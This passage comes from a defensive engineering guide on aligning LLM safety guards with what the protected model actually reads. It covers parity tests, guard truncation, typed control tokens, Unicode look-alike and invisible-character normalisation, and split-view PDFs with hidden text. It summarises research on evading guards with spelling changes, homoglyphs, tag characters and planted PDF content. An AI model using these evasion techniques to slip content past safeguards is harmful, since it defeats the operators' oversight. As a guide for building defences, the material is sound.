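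These tests measure question answering and programming, not refusals. A byte-level model that reads "umb-rella" easily may still answer instead of refusing if its refusal training contained only "umbrella", and its better comprehension could make the answer more useful to an attacker. But the broken word is much closer to the original in bytes than in tokens, so a byte-level model's refusals might generalise to it more easily. A direct test would give Olmo 3 and Bolmo the same refusal training and compare how often broken words overturn their refusals.

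## Making the safeguard and the model read the same input

Fixing a pipeline mismatch is mostly ordinary engineering, and it starts with an inventory of every component that reads or rewrites a message.

### The inventory

The list for a typical system has seven entries. The first is the gateway, the server software that accepts requests and passes them on. The others are a keyword filter, the guard model, a retrieval store (a searchable collection of documents from which the system adds passages to the prompt), the protected model, the tools that the model can call, and the logs. Logs are included because an investigator can't find the differences they need if only a cleaned-up copy of each message was kept.

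For each component, the operator records the form of its input, any normalisation, the tokeniser and its version, the length limit, and the output, including what the labels mean. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Meta's first Prompt Guard classified "hello!" as an injection, and that its developers explained that the "jailbreak" label was closer to the usual definition of prompt injection. An operator who blocked inputs labelled "injection" would have blocked harmless greetings.

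Suppose a shop forbids its assistant to discuss umbrellas. A customer pastes in a long newsletter article, copied from a PDF, and asks for a summary. Near the end, a line break splits "umbrella" into "umb-" and "rella". The system saves pasted articles in its retrieval store and gives the model the saved copy. The figures below are invented.

| Component | Input | Changes to the text | Tokeniser | Length limit | Output |
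|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | text from the browser | none | none | 1 MB | passes on everything |
| Keyword filter | text from the gateway | lower case | none | none | "no match" |
| Guard model | text from the gateway | none | its own (690 tokens) | 512 tokens, drops the rest | "benign" |
| Retrieval store | text from the gateway | joins words hyphenated at line ends | none | none | saves the joined text |
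| Protected model | text from the retrieval store | none | its own (655 tokens) | 128,000 tokens | a summary that recommends an umbrella |

Neither safeguard read the same text as the model. The guard received 512 of the 690 tokens and missed the broken word, which comes at about token 600. The keyword filter received the whole article but ran before the retrieval store joined the two halves of the word, so it searched for "umbrella" in a text that contained only "umb-" and "rella". Each component did what its designers intended, so testing them one at a time would not have found either problem.

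### Parity tests

A parity test sends one message through the running system and compares what each component received. The simplest version checks that the guard and the model received the same user text, ignoring their templates. Storing a hash (a short value computed from a text, which almost certainly changes if the text does) makes this check light enough to run on live traffic. For retrieved documents, OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a security guide from a non-profit foundation, recommends logging the identifiers and hashes of the passages that entered the prompt.

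The next comparison is between tokens. If the guard and the model share a tokeniser, their two lists of token numbers for the user's text should be identical. If they don't, the numbers aren't comparable, but both lists should still decode to the same text *x*:

decode_guard(*t*_guard) = decode_model(*t*_model) = *x*.

A truncated list fails this test, and so does the output of a tokeniser that lowercases text or strips accents. The operator has to record differences in case and accents as expected, or the test will fail on every message.

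A further check compares the raw text with the canonical text, which is the text after normalisation. When the two differ, the guard scores both. In the newsletter example, with the whole article in range, the guard might give the raw version a score of 0.04 and the joined version 0.93. If the blocking threshold is 0.5, the line break was hiding content that the guard would otherwise have blocked. A difference in the text alone is much weaker evidence of hidden content, because the two ways of encoding the é in "café" also produce one.

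An operator should raise an alert when:

- the model received words or passages that the guard did not;
- the guard's verdict changes between the raw and the canonical text;
- the user's part of the prompt contains a reserved control token;
- a check returned "skipped", or returned nothing.

Differences in capitals, accents or token counts can go in the log. An unusually high number of tokens per character suggests odd text, as with the shifted passage that took 294 tokens instead of 128, but program code and many languages also take more tokens per character.

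Parity tests should also run after every software update, using a few fixed sentences with known token numbers. A tokeniser is usually stored as an editable text file, and NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* warns that someone with write access could change which tokens the model receives while the prompt still looks normal. NVIDIA recommends keeping tokenisers under version control, verifying them in storage and at runtime, and logging more than the text.

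### Length limits and chunk boundaries

Google's Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and replies, has changed how it handles long input. In mid-2025, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* listed a 2,000-token limit for the injection and jailbreak filter and stated that longer input would reduce accuracy without causing an error. The *Model Armor release notes* record that on 28 July 2025 the limit rose to 10,000 tokens and the filter began to return a "skipped" status for longer input in which it found no match. The limit is now 65,536 tokens, according to Google Cloud, and "skipped" remains distinct from "no match found".

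The new status helps only if the application acts on it. If the application blocks only definite matches, it treats a skipped check as a pass, and the failure is silent again. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, part of the documentation for the testing tool Promptfoo, notes that a normal reply from the model does not prove that screening ran, and advises operators to count skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones.

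An attachment can bypass a guard completely if the request contains only a link to the file or its identifier. *Model Armor*, from the documentation for the LiteLLM gateway, explains that the gateway never receives the contents of such files, so it blocks these requests by default. If operators turn off this blocking, the files pass through unscanned.

Meta advises operators to split typed text to fit a guard's short window. A split can cut a phrase in two, so the pieces should overlap. If each piece holds *L* tokens and shares *O* tokens with the next, every phrase of up to *O* + 1 tokens appears whole in at least one piece. With *L* = 512 and *O* = 128, that covers phrases of up to 129 tokens, and the newsletter article would need two pieces.

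Scanning more windows also produces more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of *n* windows with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At *f* = 1%, that is 2% for the newsletter article. A document at Google's limit of 65,536 tokens would need 171 windows, which would raise the figure to 82%. Real errors are not independent, so the true number is probably lower, but a threshold chosen on short prompts is unsuitable for long documents. One remedy is to send flagged windows to a larger guard before blocking.

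The software that cuts the text should count tokens with the guard's own tokeniser. A common estimate, which Google also uses, is four characters per token, so 2,048 characters should fit in a window of 512 tokens. The shifted passage mentioned above averaged only 2.1 characters per token, so 2,048 characters of similar text would take about 980 tokens and the guard would lose nearly half of them. Counting with the wrong tokeniser causes the same kind of error. LangChain, a popular library for building AI applications, has a text splitter (*from tiktoken encoder*) that counts with GPT-2's encoding by default, which may match neither the guard's tokeniser nor the model's.

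Cutting text in the middle of a word changes the tokens too. A tokeniser wrapper in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, divides very long text after a fixed number of characters and encodes each part separately. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, "raining" is normally rain·ing, but if the cut falls after "rai", it becomes ra·i·n·ing. A parity test would reveal this only if it used a long document rather than a short prompt. Cutting at spaces avoids most of these changes.

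### Checks that run too early

The keyword filter in the example failed because it ran before the last rewrite. Programmers have long known about this kind of mistake. Under the Java coding rules from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, programmers should normalise a string before validating it. OpenSSF's *Canonicalize Input Before Validating* gives the same advice and links to CWE-180, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses for validating before normalising.

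In a language model system, the decisive check belongs after the last component that changes the text. An early filter is still useful because it removes obvious cases with little computation, but its "no match" result applies only to the version it received. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests, among other measures, using a separate model to confirm that the final prompt is safe. The cleaning step may need several passes, since removing one hidden character can create another. Sample code from AWS repeats the step until the text stops changing.

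Some text re-enters the system after the check, as when tools return web pages or caches return earlier results, and it is often not checked again. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes treating any decoded or transformed content as untrusted until a classifier has judged the new version. This is a design principle, and the full design that Schwarz builds on it has not yet been tested. The main drawback is extra guard calls, which the operator can reduce by storing the hash of each text the guard has passed and calling the guard again only when the hash changes.

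### Control tokens and token numbers

Users can type the written form of each reserved marker in the chat template. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that tokenisers often convert this written form into the reserved token, even in untrusted text. The model may then mistake part of the user's message for the start of a new turn.

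The fix is to encode user text with control tokens switched off, so that a typed marker becomes a string of ordinary tokens. In Willison's example with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the marker for the assistant's turn becomes one reserved number by default, but six ordinary tokens with Hugging Face's `split_special_tokens` setting. Willison expected the library's chat-template function to handle this automatically, but wanted confirmation. Since that function inserts its own markers as text before tokenising, operators would be wise to check that a prompt containing a typed marker has exactly as many reserved tokens as the same prompt without it.

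Another option is to reject such text, as tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser library, does by default. A copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork also documents a function that encodes everything as plain text. Rejection can block legitimate users. On a forum run by the coding company Sourcegraph, krzysztop asked in *Disallowed special token found* how to get a coding assistant to accept the files of a project about language models, which contained these markers. Encoding the markers as plain text would have let the assistant read the files.

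Interfaces that accept token numbers instead of text create a similar problem. A user can submit a reserved number directly, or a non-canonical sequence such as ra·in·ing, and a guard that works on text has nothing to read until something decodes the list. The safest policy is to accept only text from untrusted users. If an application must accept numbers, it can refuse reserved ones, decode the rest for the guard, and check that

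encode(decode(*t*)) = *t*.

For ra·in·ing, decoding gives "raining" and encoding that gives rain·ing, so the check fails. The application can then reject the list or use the re-encoded version. Conversation histories stored as tokens can also fail the check, because models sometimes generate non-canonical sequences themselves.

### Choosing the guard's tokeniser

A guard can share the protected model's tokeniser or use a different one, and an operator can also run several guards side by side. Sharing makes parity tests exact and ensures that both models receive a broken word in the same pieces, but both may have trouble with those pieces. A different tokeniser may keep a word whole when the model receives it in fragments, or the reverse.

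Some tokenisers seem to suit guards better. In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) found that small spelling changes misled classifiers with BPE and WordPiece tokenisers but none of those with Unigram. They tested one classifier of each type on each of three tasks. The percentages below, calculated from their results, are the shares of 1,000 malicious samples that each classifier still caught after they tried the spelling changes on the samples it had originally detected.

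| Task | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 60.9% | 51.8% | 35.6% |
| Spam | 93.9% | 20.9% | 99.8% |
| Toxic language | 58.6% | 18.8% | 87.7% |

The changes did not reduce the Unigram classifier's detection rate on prompt injection, but that rate was only 35.6%, so the BPE classifier remained the better guard. The classifiers also differed in architecture and training, so the tokeniser may not fully explain the results. Operators should therefore compare guards' detection rates on altered text rather than choose by tokeniser alone.

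An operator who can't replace a guard may be able to put a Unigram tokeniser in front of it. Suppose a customer types "menumbrella", leaving out the space in "men umbrella". A WordPiece tokeniser might take "menu" first and leave "mbrella" to be broken up further. Unigram compares whole divisions:

- men·umbrella: 1/5,000 × 1/100,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁹
- menu·m·brella: 1/50,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

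With these invented values it chooses the first, which is 100,000 times as probable. The software then looks up "men" and "umbrella" in the guard's own vocabulary, and the guard's tokeniser splits any piece that is missing. Schulz and colleagues report that this cut the average success rate of the spelling changes from 33.1% to 12.6% across the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers, with no retraining. For spam, the success rate fell from 78.9% to 29.7% with WordPiece but only from 4.3% to 4.1% with BPE. All the samples were malicious, so the test does not show whether the extra step causes more false alarms.

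Running several guards and blocking an input when any of them flags it could help more. If two guards each miss 10% of attacks independently, together they miss 1%, while if each has a false positive rate of 1%, their combined rate is about 2%. But guards trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks, and using different tokenisers removes only one cause of this overlap. A second guard is most useful if its training data differs as well.

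Vendors have also changed their guards. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) used character changes and other alterations to evade six commercial and open guards, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. Meta had released Prompt Guard 2 by the time their paper appeared in conference proceedings in August 2025. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe the new model's tokeniser as hardened against fragmented words and inserted spaces, but they don't link the change to that study. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to migrate to the new model, which it describes as a drop-in replacement.

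On Meta's private English benchmark, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. Meta credits the increase to a new training objective, so the result doesn't show that the tokeniser change helped. Schulz and colleagues cite work by a researcher named Chester in which altered text misled Prompt Guard 2 despite this change. The same method could affect other Unigram classifiers, though the altered text was often too garbled for the protected model to understand fully. An operator still using the first version has good reason to upgrade, but should test the new one on altered text from their own application.

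### Identical tokens, different verdicts

A guard needs the same tokens as the model to judge exactly what the model processes. But the two may still reach different verdicts on identical tokens, because each has its own embedding table and weights.

A guard can miss attacks even when it comes from the same model family as the model it protects. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard, a fine-tuned Llama model, missed jailbreak prompts when their wording was disguised. Fine-tuning had taught it a set of safety categories, but evidently not how to apply them to every form of text.

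*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) showed that even a guard that receives a text in full can be led to base its verdict on a harmless part of it. Putting reserved tokens around the untrusted text changed most results by less than one percentage point. Training a three-billion-parameter guard to score each text at least as high as its most harmful part helped far more, cutting attack success from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6% on kinds of attack absent from the training data. However, an adaptive search with access to the trained guard's scores still got 47 of 50 harmful items past it, or 34 when reserved tokens were added.

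## Normalising characters before classification

If someone spells "umbrella" with unusual characters, a guard and a model can both fail to recognise the word, even when they receive identical text. A keyword filter finds no match, and a classifier receives fragments instead of a familiar word. Normalising the text first removes many of these alterations without retraining.

Suppose the shop forbids talk of umbrellas and a customer types "ｕmb rellа". The word has been altered in four ways. The "u" is a full-width letter, a form meant for East Asian typesetting. A space splits the word, an invisible character separates the two l's, and the last letter is a Cyrillic а. The table shows the Unicode code points after each step. They are in hexadecimal, so é, number 233, is written 00E9.

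| Step | Code points afterwards |
|---|---|
| Keep the raw input | FF55 006D 0062 0020 0072 0065 006C E0020 006C 0430 |
| Apply a normal form (here NFKC) | 0075 006D 0062 0020 0072 0065 006C E0020 006C 0430 |
| Map look-alike characters | 0075 006D 0062 0020 0072 0065 006C E0020 006C 0061 |
| Remove invisible characters | 0075 006D 0062 0020 0072 0065 006C 006C 0061 |
| Repair spacing | 0075 006D 0062 0072 0065 006C 006C 0061 |

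The last row is plain "umbrella". The system then logs each change and its position. The log should give code points as numbers, because a character that is invisible in a message is also invisible in a log viewer. Finally, the system sends the same normalised text to the keyword filter, the guard, the retrieval store and the model. If each component normalised its own copy, two versions of the same software could produce different text and recreate the mismatch.

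Removing a character can undo normalisation. If an invisible character separates the e of "café" from its accent, normalisation can't combine the two, and they stay separate after the invisible character is removed. The system should therefore normalise the text again at the end. Cutting normalised text into windows for a guard doesn't undo normalisation, but joining two normalised texts can, so the system should also normalise again after it joins a message to a retrieved passage.

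### NFC and NFKC

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (UAX #15, 2026) defines four normal forms. NFC merges only sequences that represent the same character and should look the same. It breaks characters into their parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and recombines them, so é becomes U+00E9 whether it was written as one character or as e followed by a combining accent. NFC never alters unaccented English text, and most other text is already in this form. NFD skips the recombining step.

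NFKC also merges characters that represent the same thing but may look different. It turns the full-width "u" into an ordinary one, the single character "ﬁ" into two letters, and a superscript 5 into a normal 5. (NFKD does the same without recombining.) These changes lose information, so a customer's request for a parasol 1¼ m wide becomes a request for one 11⁄4 m wide. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text and compares it to changing capitals to lower case, which helps in matching words but is not always appropriate.

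NFKC leaves the Cyrillic а in the example unchanged because neither form merges characters on appearance alone. Cyrillic а and Latin a are letters of different alphabets, and Unicode defines no equivalence between them. Merging look-alikes would also break ordinary operations such as lower-casing, since Cyrillic capital В looks like Latin B but its lower-case form is в, not b.

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested look-alike characters against a classifier that detects machine-written text. When they replaced about 60 characters per text with look-alikes, 41% of the machine-written texts escaped detection. Applying NFKC left that figure at 41%, while mapping the look-alikes to Latin letters with a lookup table reduced it to 2%. The 2% may understate how many texts would escape under other attacks, since the table covered common look-alikes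 and the attack probably used the same ones. The detector also labelled 76.3% of human-written academic abstracts as machine-written at its default threshold. The finding that NFKC made no difference is safer to generalise, because it follows from how the standard defines NFKC.

### Mapping look-alikes

The usual source for such a table is the confusables list, which belongs to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), or UTS #39. Each line maps a character to a prototype. The line for the Cyrillic с, for example, starts "0441 ; 0063", where 0063 is the Latin c. To compare two strings, software computes a skeleton of each. For left-to-right text without direction controls, it does this in four steps:

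1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings *X* and *Y* are confusable if skeleton(*X*) = skeleton(*Y*).

A skeleton is suitable for comparison but not for reading. The list maps m to rn, which looks similar in many fonts, so the skeleton of "umbrella" is "urnbrella". A keyword filter can compare skeletons if it also converts its own list of forbidden words to skeletons. The Unicode Consortium likens skeletons to hash codes and warns that they can change between Unicode versions, so an operator who stores them has to recompute them after an update. A guard model would receive the skeleton as a misspelled word, so a smaller table that maps only foreign look-alikes to Latin letters works better for it.

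The order of steps matters when the table comes from the confusables list. The blogger paultendo notes in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* that the list and NFKC give different results for 31 characters. For example, the list maps ſ, the long s of old printed books, to f, while NFKC maps it to s. Applying the table first therefore turns "ſun" into "fun", whereas applying NFKC first gives the intended "sun".

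Any table of lookalike characters will also have gaps. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo reports finding these characters by scanning 230 fonts. Nearly half are vertical strokes from obscure scripts. These strokes are rare enough in ordinary messages that an operator could flag them without knowing which letter they imitate.

Applying even a small table to every word would damage other languages. The Russian for "umbrella" is "зонт". A table that replaces the Cyrillic о with a Latin o leaves a word in two alphabets, which the guard's tokeniser would probably split into odd pieces. The same standard offers a test that avoids most of this damage. Give every character *c* the set of scripts that use it, and take the intersection over the word:

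scripts(*X*) = ⋂ scripts(*c*), for all *c* in *X*.

The word "umbrellа" ends in a Cyrillic letter, so the intersection of {Latin} and {Cyrillic} is empty. The word therefore mixes scripts, and the table applies. For "зонт", the intersection is {Cyrillic}, so the word stays unchanged. Digits and punctuation count as belonging to every script. The test treats the Japanese scripts as one writing system, so ordinary Japanese passes.

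Testing each word separately, after splitting at hyphens, allows for messages in two languages and compounds such as "PDF-файл" ("PDF file"), but it misses words made entirely of look-alikes. The standard's example is "ѕсоре", which is all Cyrillic but looks like the English word "scope". Mapping all such words would be a mistake, because some are real Russian words, including а ("and") and с ("with"). For domain names, the Consortium suggests considering the context. A Cyrillic imitation of "circle" is plausible before a Cyrillic ending but suspicious before ".com". By the same reasoning, a safeguard should map a lone word of look-alikes if the rest of the message is in English, but not if it is in Russian.

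### Invisible characters in real traffic

The invisible character in the example, E0020, belongs to Unicode's tag block, which duplicates the basic Latin characters in a form that most fonts don't display. Security researchers made the block well known by using it to hide whole instructions that an AI assistant might read and follow but a person wouldn't see. Microsoft (2026) searched email for such instructions and found phishing instead. Senders of dubious loan offers had put E0020 in the middle of words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words.

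The search matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, and the technique remained common on weekdays until mid-May. According to Microsoft, its other checks, including sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. A guard in a chat window usually has no sender or link to assess, so it depends more on the text.

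Microsoft's first detection rule matched every tag character, so it kept catching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. The Welsh flag emoji, for example, is a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell "gbwls" and a closing tag. After Microsoft excluded the three emoji, most of the remaining matches before the campaign came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

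ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that relayed the phishing emails, told Microsoft that its moderation system gives a message the same verdict with or without invisible characters. Any operator can run this comparison on their own guard.

### Stripping, flagging and rejecting

Some invisible characters are part of correct spelling. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting. One example from the Unicode Consortium is a word that means "a letter" with the non-joiner and "names" without it. A Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also needs a non-joiner, while the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display correctly. Joiners also hold many emoji together. Removing the joiner from the "face in clouds" emoji leaves a blank face and a picture of fog.

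The standard has rules for where joiners and non-joiners belong. One permits a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. Others permit both characters in Indic scripts after the sign that suppresses a consonant's vowel. A non-joiner inside "umbrella" meets neither condition, so software can remove it without changing Persian text. Emoji need a separate exception. The rules are for identifiers such as usernames, so an operator should first test them on ordinary messages in the relevant languages.

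Direction controls need different treatment because they change the order in which text appears. With the right control, text stored as "allerbmu" displays as "umbrella". Removing the control leaves "allerbmu", so a keyword filter still misses the word. The full skeleton procedure handles this by putting characters into display order before comparing them. Hebrew and Arabic writers have legitimate uses for direction marks. The Consortium's rules for the display name in an email address allow three simple marks but forbid controls that affect a whole stretch of text.

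A reasonable policy for chat messages would therefore vary by character:

| Characters | Legitimate use | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | three flag emoji | keep those exact sequences, strip and flag the rest |
| Joiners and non-joiners | Persian, Indic scripts, emoji | keep where needed, strip elsewhere |
| Zero-width spaces | word breaks in Thai and Khmer, web layout | strip between Latin letters |
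| Simple direction marks | Hebrew and Arabic | keep |
| Direction overrides | rare in messages | flag, and give the guard the displayed order |

Stripping invisible characters from a word restores it, but also destroys the evidence that they were there unless the log keeps it. If the system only flags the characters, it keeps the evidence but the guard still receives a broken word. Microsoft recommends both stripping and flagging for tag characters, which are so rare in ordinary email that their presence is a strong warning.

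Rejecting a message is harder to justify, since a customer who pastes in a Welsh flag emoji should not get an error message. Rejection suits fields with few valid characters, such as order numbers. The Consortium makes a similar distinction for email addresses. A service may refuse to register an address that breaks the rules, but for incoming mail it should only flag the address or filter its display name.

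### Spaces, digits and repeated letters

Li and colleagues note that a space inside a word always breaks its tokens, because the pre-tokeniser splits text at spaces before any merges apply. The difficulty of repairing the word depends on where the spaces fall. Software can easily rejoin "u m b r e l l a", since ordinary text seldom contains long runs of single letters. To rejoin "umb rella", it needs a dictionary and a rule, such as joining two pieces if at least one is not a word and the result is. That rule leaves "sun shade" alone, but for the same reason it misses any split that produces two real words. It would also turn "de part" into "depart" in a message that mixes French and English.

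In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested a fuller canonicaliser, which applies several repairs in sequence before the text reaches a Polish safety classifier. It replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, repairs spacing, shortens runs of repeated characters and turns digits that stand in for letters back into letters, but leaves ordinary numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's verdicts changed. The classifier gives five verdicts per prompt, one for each category of harm.

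| Alteration | Verdicts changed, no repair | Verdicts changed, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| **Average** | **8.7%** | **3.0%** |

On average, each alteration changed about 226 of the 2,600 verdicts without the canonicaliser and 78 with it. The canonicaliser helped least with the heavy combination, apart from missing accents, which Górski and colleagues chose not to restore. Restoring accents means guessing, because "sad" is Polish for "orchard" but could also be "sąd" ("court") without its accent.

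They chose the alterations themselves, and the classifier had been trained on three of the six. They call the test a "partly closed loop" and don't claim that the result would hold against an adaptive attacker. Every prompt in the set was harmful, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms the repairs might cause. The good result for spaces may also depend on how they were inserted, since the repair is easier when there is a space between every letter.

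### Normalise at run time, not in training

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that normalising a guard's training data as well can remove the examples a classifier most needs. They trained detectors of machine-written text on raw or normalised data, then ran each on both kinds of text. The percentages below are the shares of machine-written texts caught at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

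| Training data | Raw text at run time | Normalised text at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Normalised | 79.5% | 94.5% |

One of the training sets, RAID, contains each text in its original form and in several altered forms. Normalising turned many altered texts into exact copies of the originals, and deduplication then deleted them. This removed 35.4% of a sample of 1,892 texts, including every example with look-alike characters, zero-width spaces or altered spacing. A detector trained on the remaining texts caught only 11.1% of raw texts with look-alikes and 1.1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw data raised these figures to 85.8% and 73.8%. Normalising at run time as well raised both to 97.0%, the same as for unaltered text.

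Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.7 percentage points. The difference between 94.5% and 96.6% could therefore be chance. The drop to 79.5% is harder to attribute to chance, especially as it comes almost entirely from look-alikes and zero-width spaces, two of the three alterations missing from the training data. The sensible approach for a guard is to keep altered examples in the training data and also normalise at run time, so that the guard has some protection against characters the table misses.

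Normalisation at run time made no measurable difference on English texts without altered characters. That result may not extend to other languages, because the program that Mady and colleagues used removes every accent and every invisible formatting character, including the zero-width non-joiner used in Persian. They leave its effect on non-Latin scripts as an open question.

### What the model should receive

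Damage from normalisation matters more when the protected model reads the normalised text than when only a guard does. A guard that receives "cafe" instead of "café" loses very little, but a model translating Persian or correcting a program may give a wrong answer if it works from normalised text. Collapsing spaces deletes the indentation that gives Python code its structure. Turning digits into letters could change the sunshade rating "UPF50" to "UPFso". A rule that shortened every double letter would misspell "umbrella", so such rules should act only on runs of three or more identical letters.

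An operator with varied users can split the repairs into two groups. NFC and removing stray tags and misplaced joiners do little damage, so every component can receive the resulting text. The operator can apply NFKC, look-alike mapping, spacing repair and digit reversal to a second copy that only the guard and the keyword filter read. As in the parity test, the guard scores both copies when they differ, and the system acts on the higher score. This creates no pipeline mismatch, because the guard still reads the exact text the model receives.

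The copies will be identical for most plain English messages. They will differ more often for code, mathematics and mixed-language text, where the repairs are also wrong most often. The operator should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for these kinds of text before blocking messages based on the second copy.

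## Checking documents and images against what a person sees

When a user uploads a document or image, software extracts the text from the file or shrinks the picture to a size the model accepts, then passes the result to the model and its safeguards. That result can differ from what a person sees on the screen. Normalising the extracted characters doesn't help if the extraction has already replaced one word with another.

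### Why a PDF can contain two texts

A PDF page consists largely of drawing commands. For each character, the file stores a numeric code, and the font contains the shape to draw for that code. A viewer needs only these to display the page, but searching, copying and reading aloud require actual letters, so a font can also include a table that maps codes to Unicode characters. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that nothing in the PDF standard requires the table to agree with the shapes. If the table is missing, extraction software falls back on the names of the shapes or on the raw codes, and programs differ in how they do this.

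These disagreements mattered less when the usual consequence was a garbled copy-and-paste. An assistant that summarises PDFs treats the extracted text as the document. Liu and Ming define what such an assistant needs. Let V(*D*) be the claims a person can see in document *D*, and X(*D*) the claims in the extracted text, counting only claims that matter to the task. The extraction is sound if X(*D*) contains nothing that is absent from V(*D*) or contradicts it, and complete if X(*D*) omits nothing in V(*D*). When both hold,

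X(*D*) = V(*D*).

Liu and Ming call a file that breaks this condition a split-view PDF. To find out how many kinds exist, they searched a machine-readable version of the PDF standard for places where programs might disagree, then generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF software. In 72 groups, the programs extracted different text. Many of these differences had the same cause, and merging them left 25 distinct gaps, 14 of which had no counterpart in earlier work on PDFs and language models. The gaps fall into four families:

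| Family | Gaps | What happens | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | the file declares different text for characters that are visible on the page | the page shows "raincoat" and extraction yields "umbrella" |
| Hidden text | 11 | the file contains text that a reader can't see | extraction yields an extra paragraph about umbrellas |
| Reading order | 3 | extraction returns the visible words in another order | "umbrellas: forbidden, raincoats: allowed" becomes "umbrellas raincoats forbidden allowed" |
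| Font decoding | 8 | the font information is incomplete and programs guess the letters | "sun" becomes "nus" or a string of unrelated symbols |

Only one of the four families involves hidden text. In the other three, everything in the file is visible on the page, so a filter for invisible text will not detect them.

### What seven services read

Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF processing stacks on the 25 gaps, and each gap caused a mismatch in at least one stack. Ten of the stacks can both display a page and extract its text. Adobe Acrobat was the most consistent of these, but its extracted text still differed from its display for 9 gaps, and its text export failed outright on several of the other 16 gaps. In PDFium, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, the extracted text differed from the display for 22 gaps.

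They then sent documents to seven commercial AI services through their APIs in March 2026 and asked for a short summary or the answer to a question. The planted content was false claims and wrong answers, not jailbreaks or instructions. The results therefore show that models took in text that was invisible on the page, but not that they would obey a harmful command placed there.

Every service had some of the 25 gaps, from 12 in Gemini 3 to 21 in GPT-5.4. Liu and Ming counted a gap if it worked in at least one of ten attempts. This rule is lenient, but it made little difference, since 161 of the 169 successful combinations of gap, service and task worked at least eight times out of ten. An attempt succeeded only if the model presented the planted claim as part of the document, so a warning about hidden text did not count.

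As a control, they removed the gaps from the same documents and repeated the requests 1,260 times. No reply contained a planted claim, so the models had not been making up these claims themselves.

### The route matters more than the model

The same model can receive different text from the same PDF, depending on how the PDF reaches it. The table shows how many gaps worked on each route.

| Model | Official API | Web chat | Cloud provider |
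|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | – |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | – |

Switching models on the same route often made no difference. Three Anthropic models of very different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were open to the same 15 gaps, presumably because they share one ingestion service. Running a model on one's own computer did not help either. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular applications for doing so, passed on the planted text for 16 and 17 gaps respectively, because each has its own PDF extractor.

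Gemini's web chat was an exception only for shorter documents. It resisted all 25 gaps on one-page documents, and still did when Liu and Ming added harmless filler pages before the planted page to make documents of 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of the 25 gaps worked. The outputs suggest that the service reads images of the pages in shorter documents but switches to extracted text in long ones, probably because processing many page images takes a lot of computation. The user receives no sign of a change. A team that tested only short documents would have concluded that the service was safe.

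An operator can use these gaps to detect changes in a document extractor by regularly uploading a few of the test files, because different extractors return different text for them. A four-page test document was enough to tell all 16 stacks apart, and two files separated seven PDF loaders available in LangChain. With a hosted service, the results indicate the kind of extractor in use but not its exact version. A change such as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which closed three of the 21 gaps, would still show up. The results belong in the pipeline inventory next to the parity tests.

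### Four defences for PDFs

The simplest defence is a filter in the extraction software that drops text a reader can't see. OpenDataLoader, an extractor that advertises such filters, blocked some kinds of hidden text, but 11 of the 25 gaps could still be exploited. Kimi, one of the seven services, seemed to remove hidden paragraphs but not short hidden additions to a visible line. Such filters are worth having, but each catches only the hiding methods its developers anticipated.

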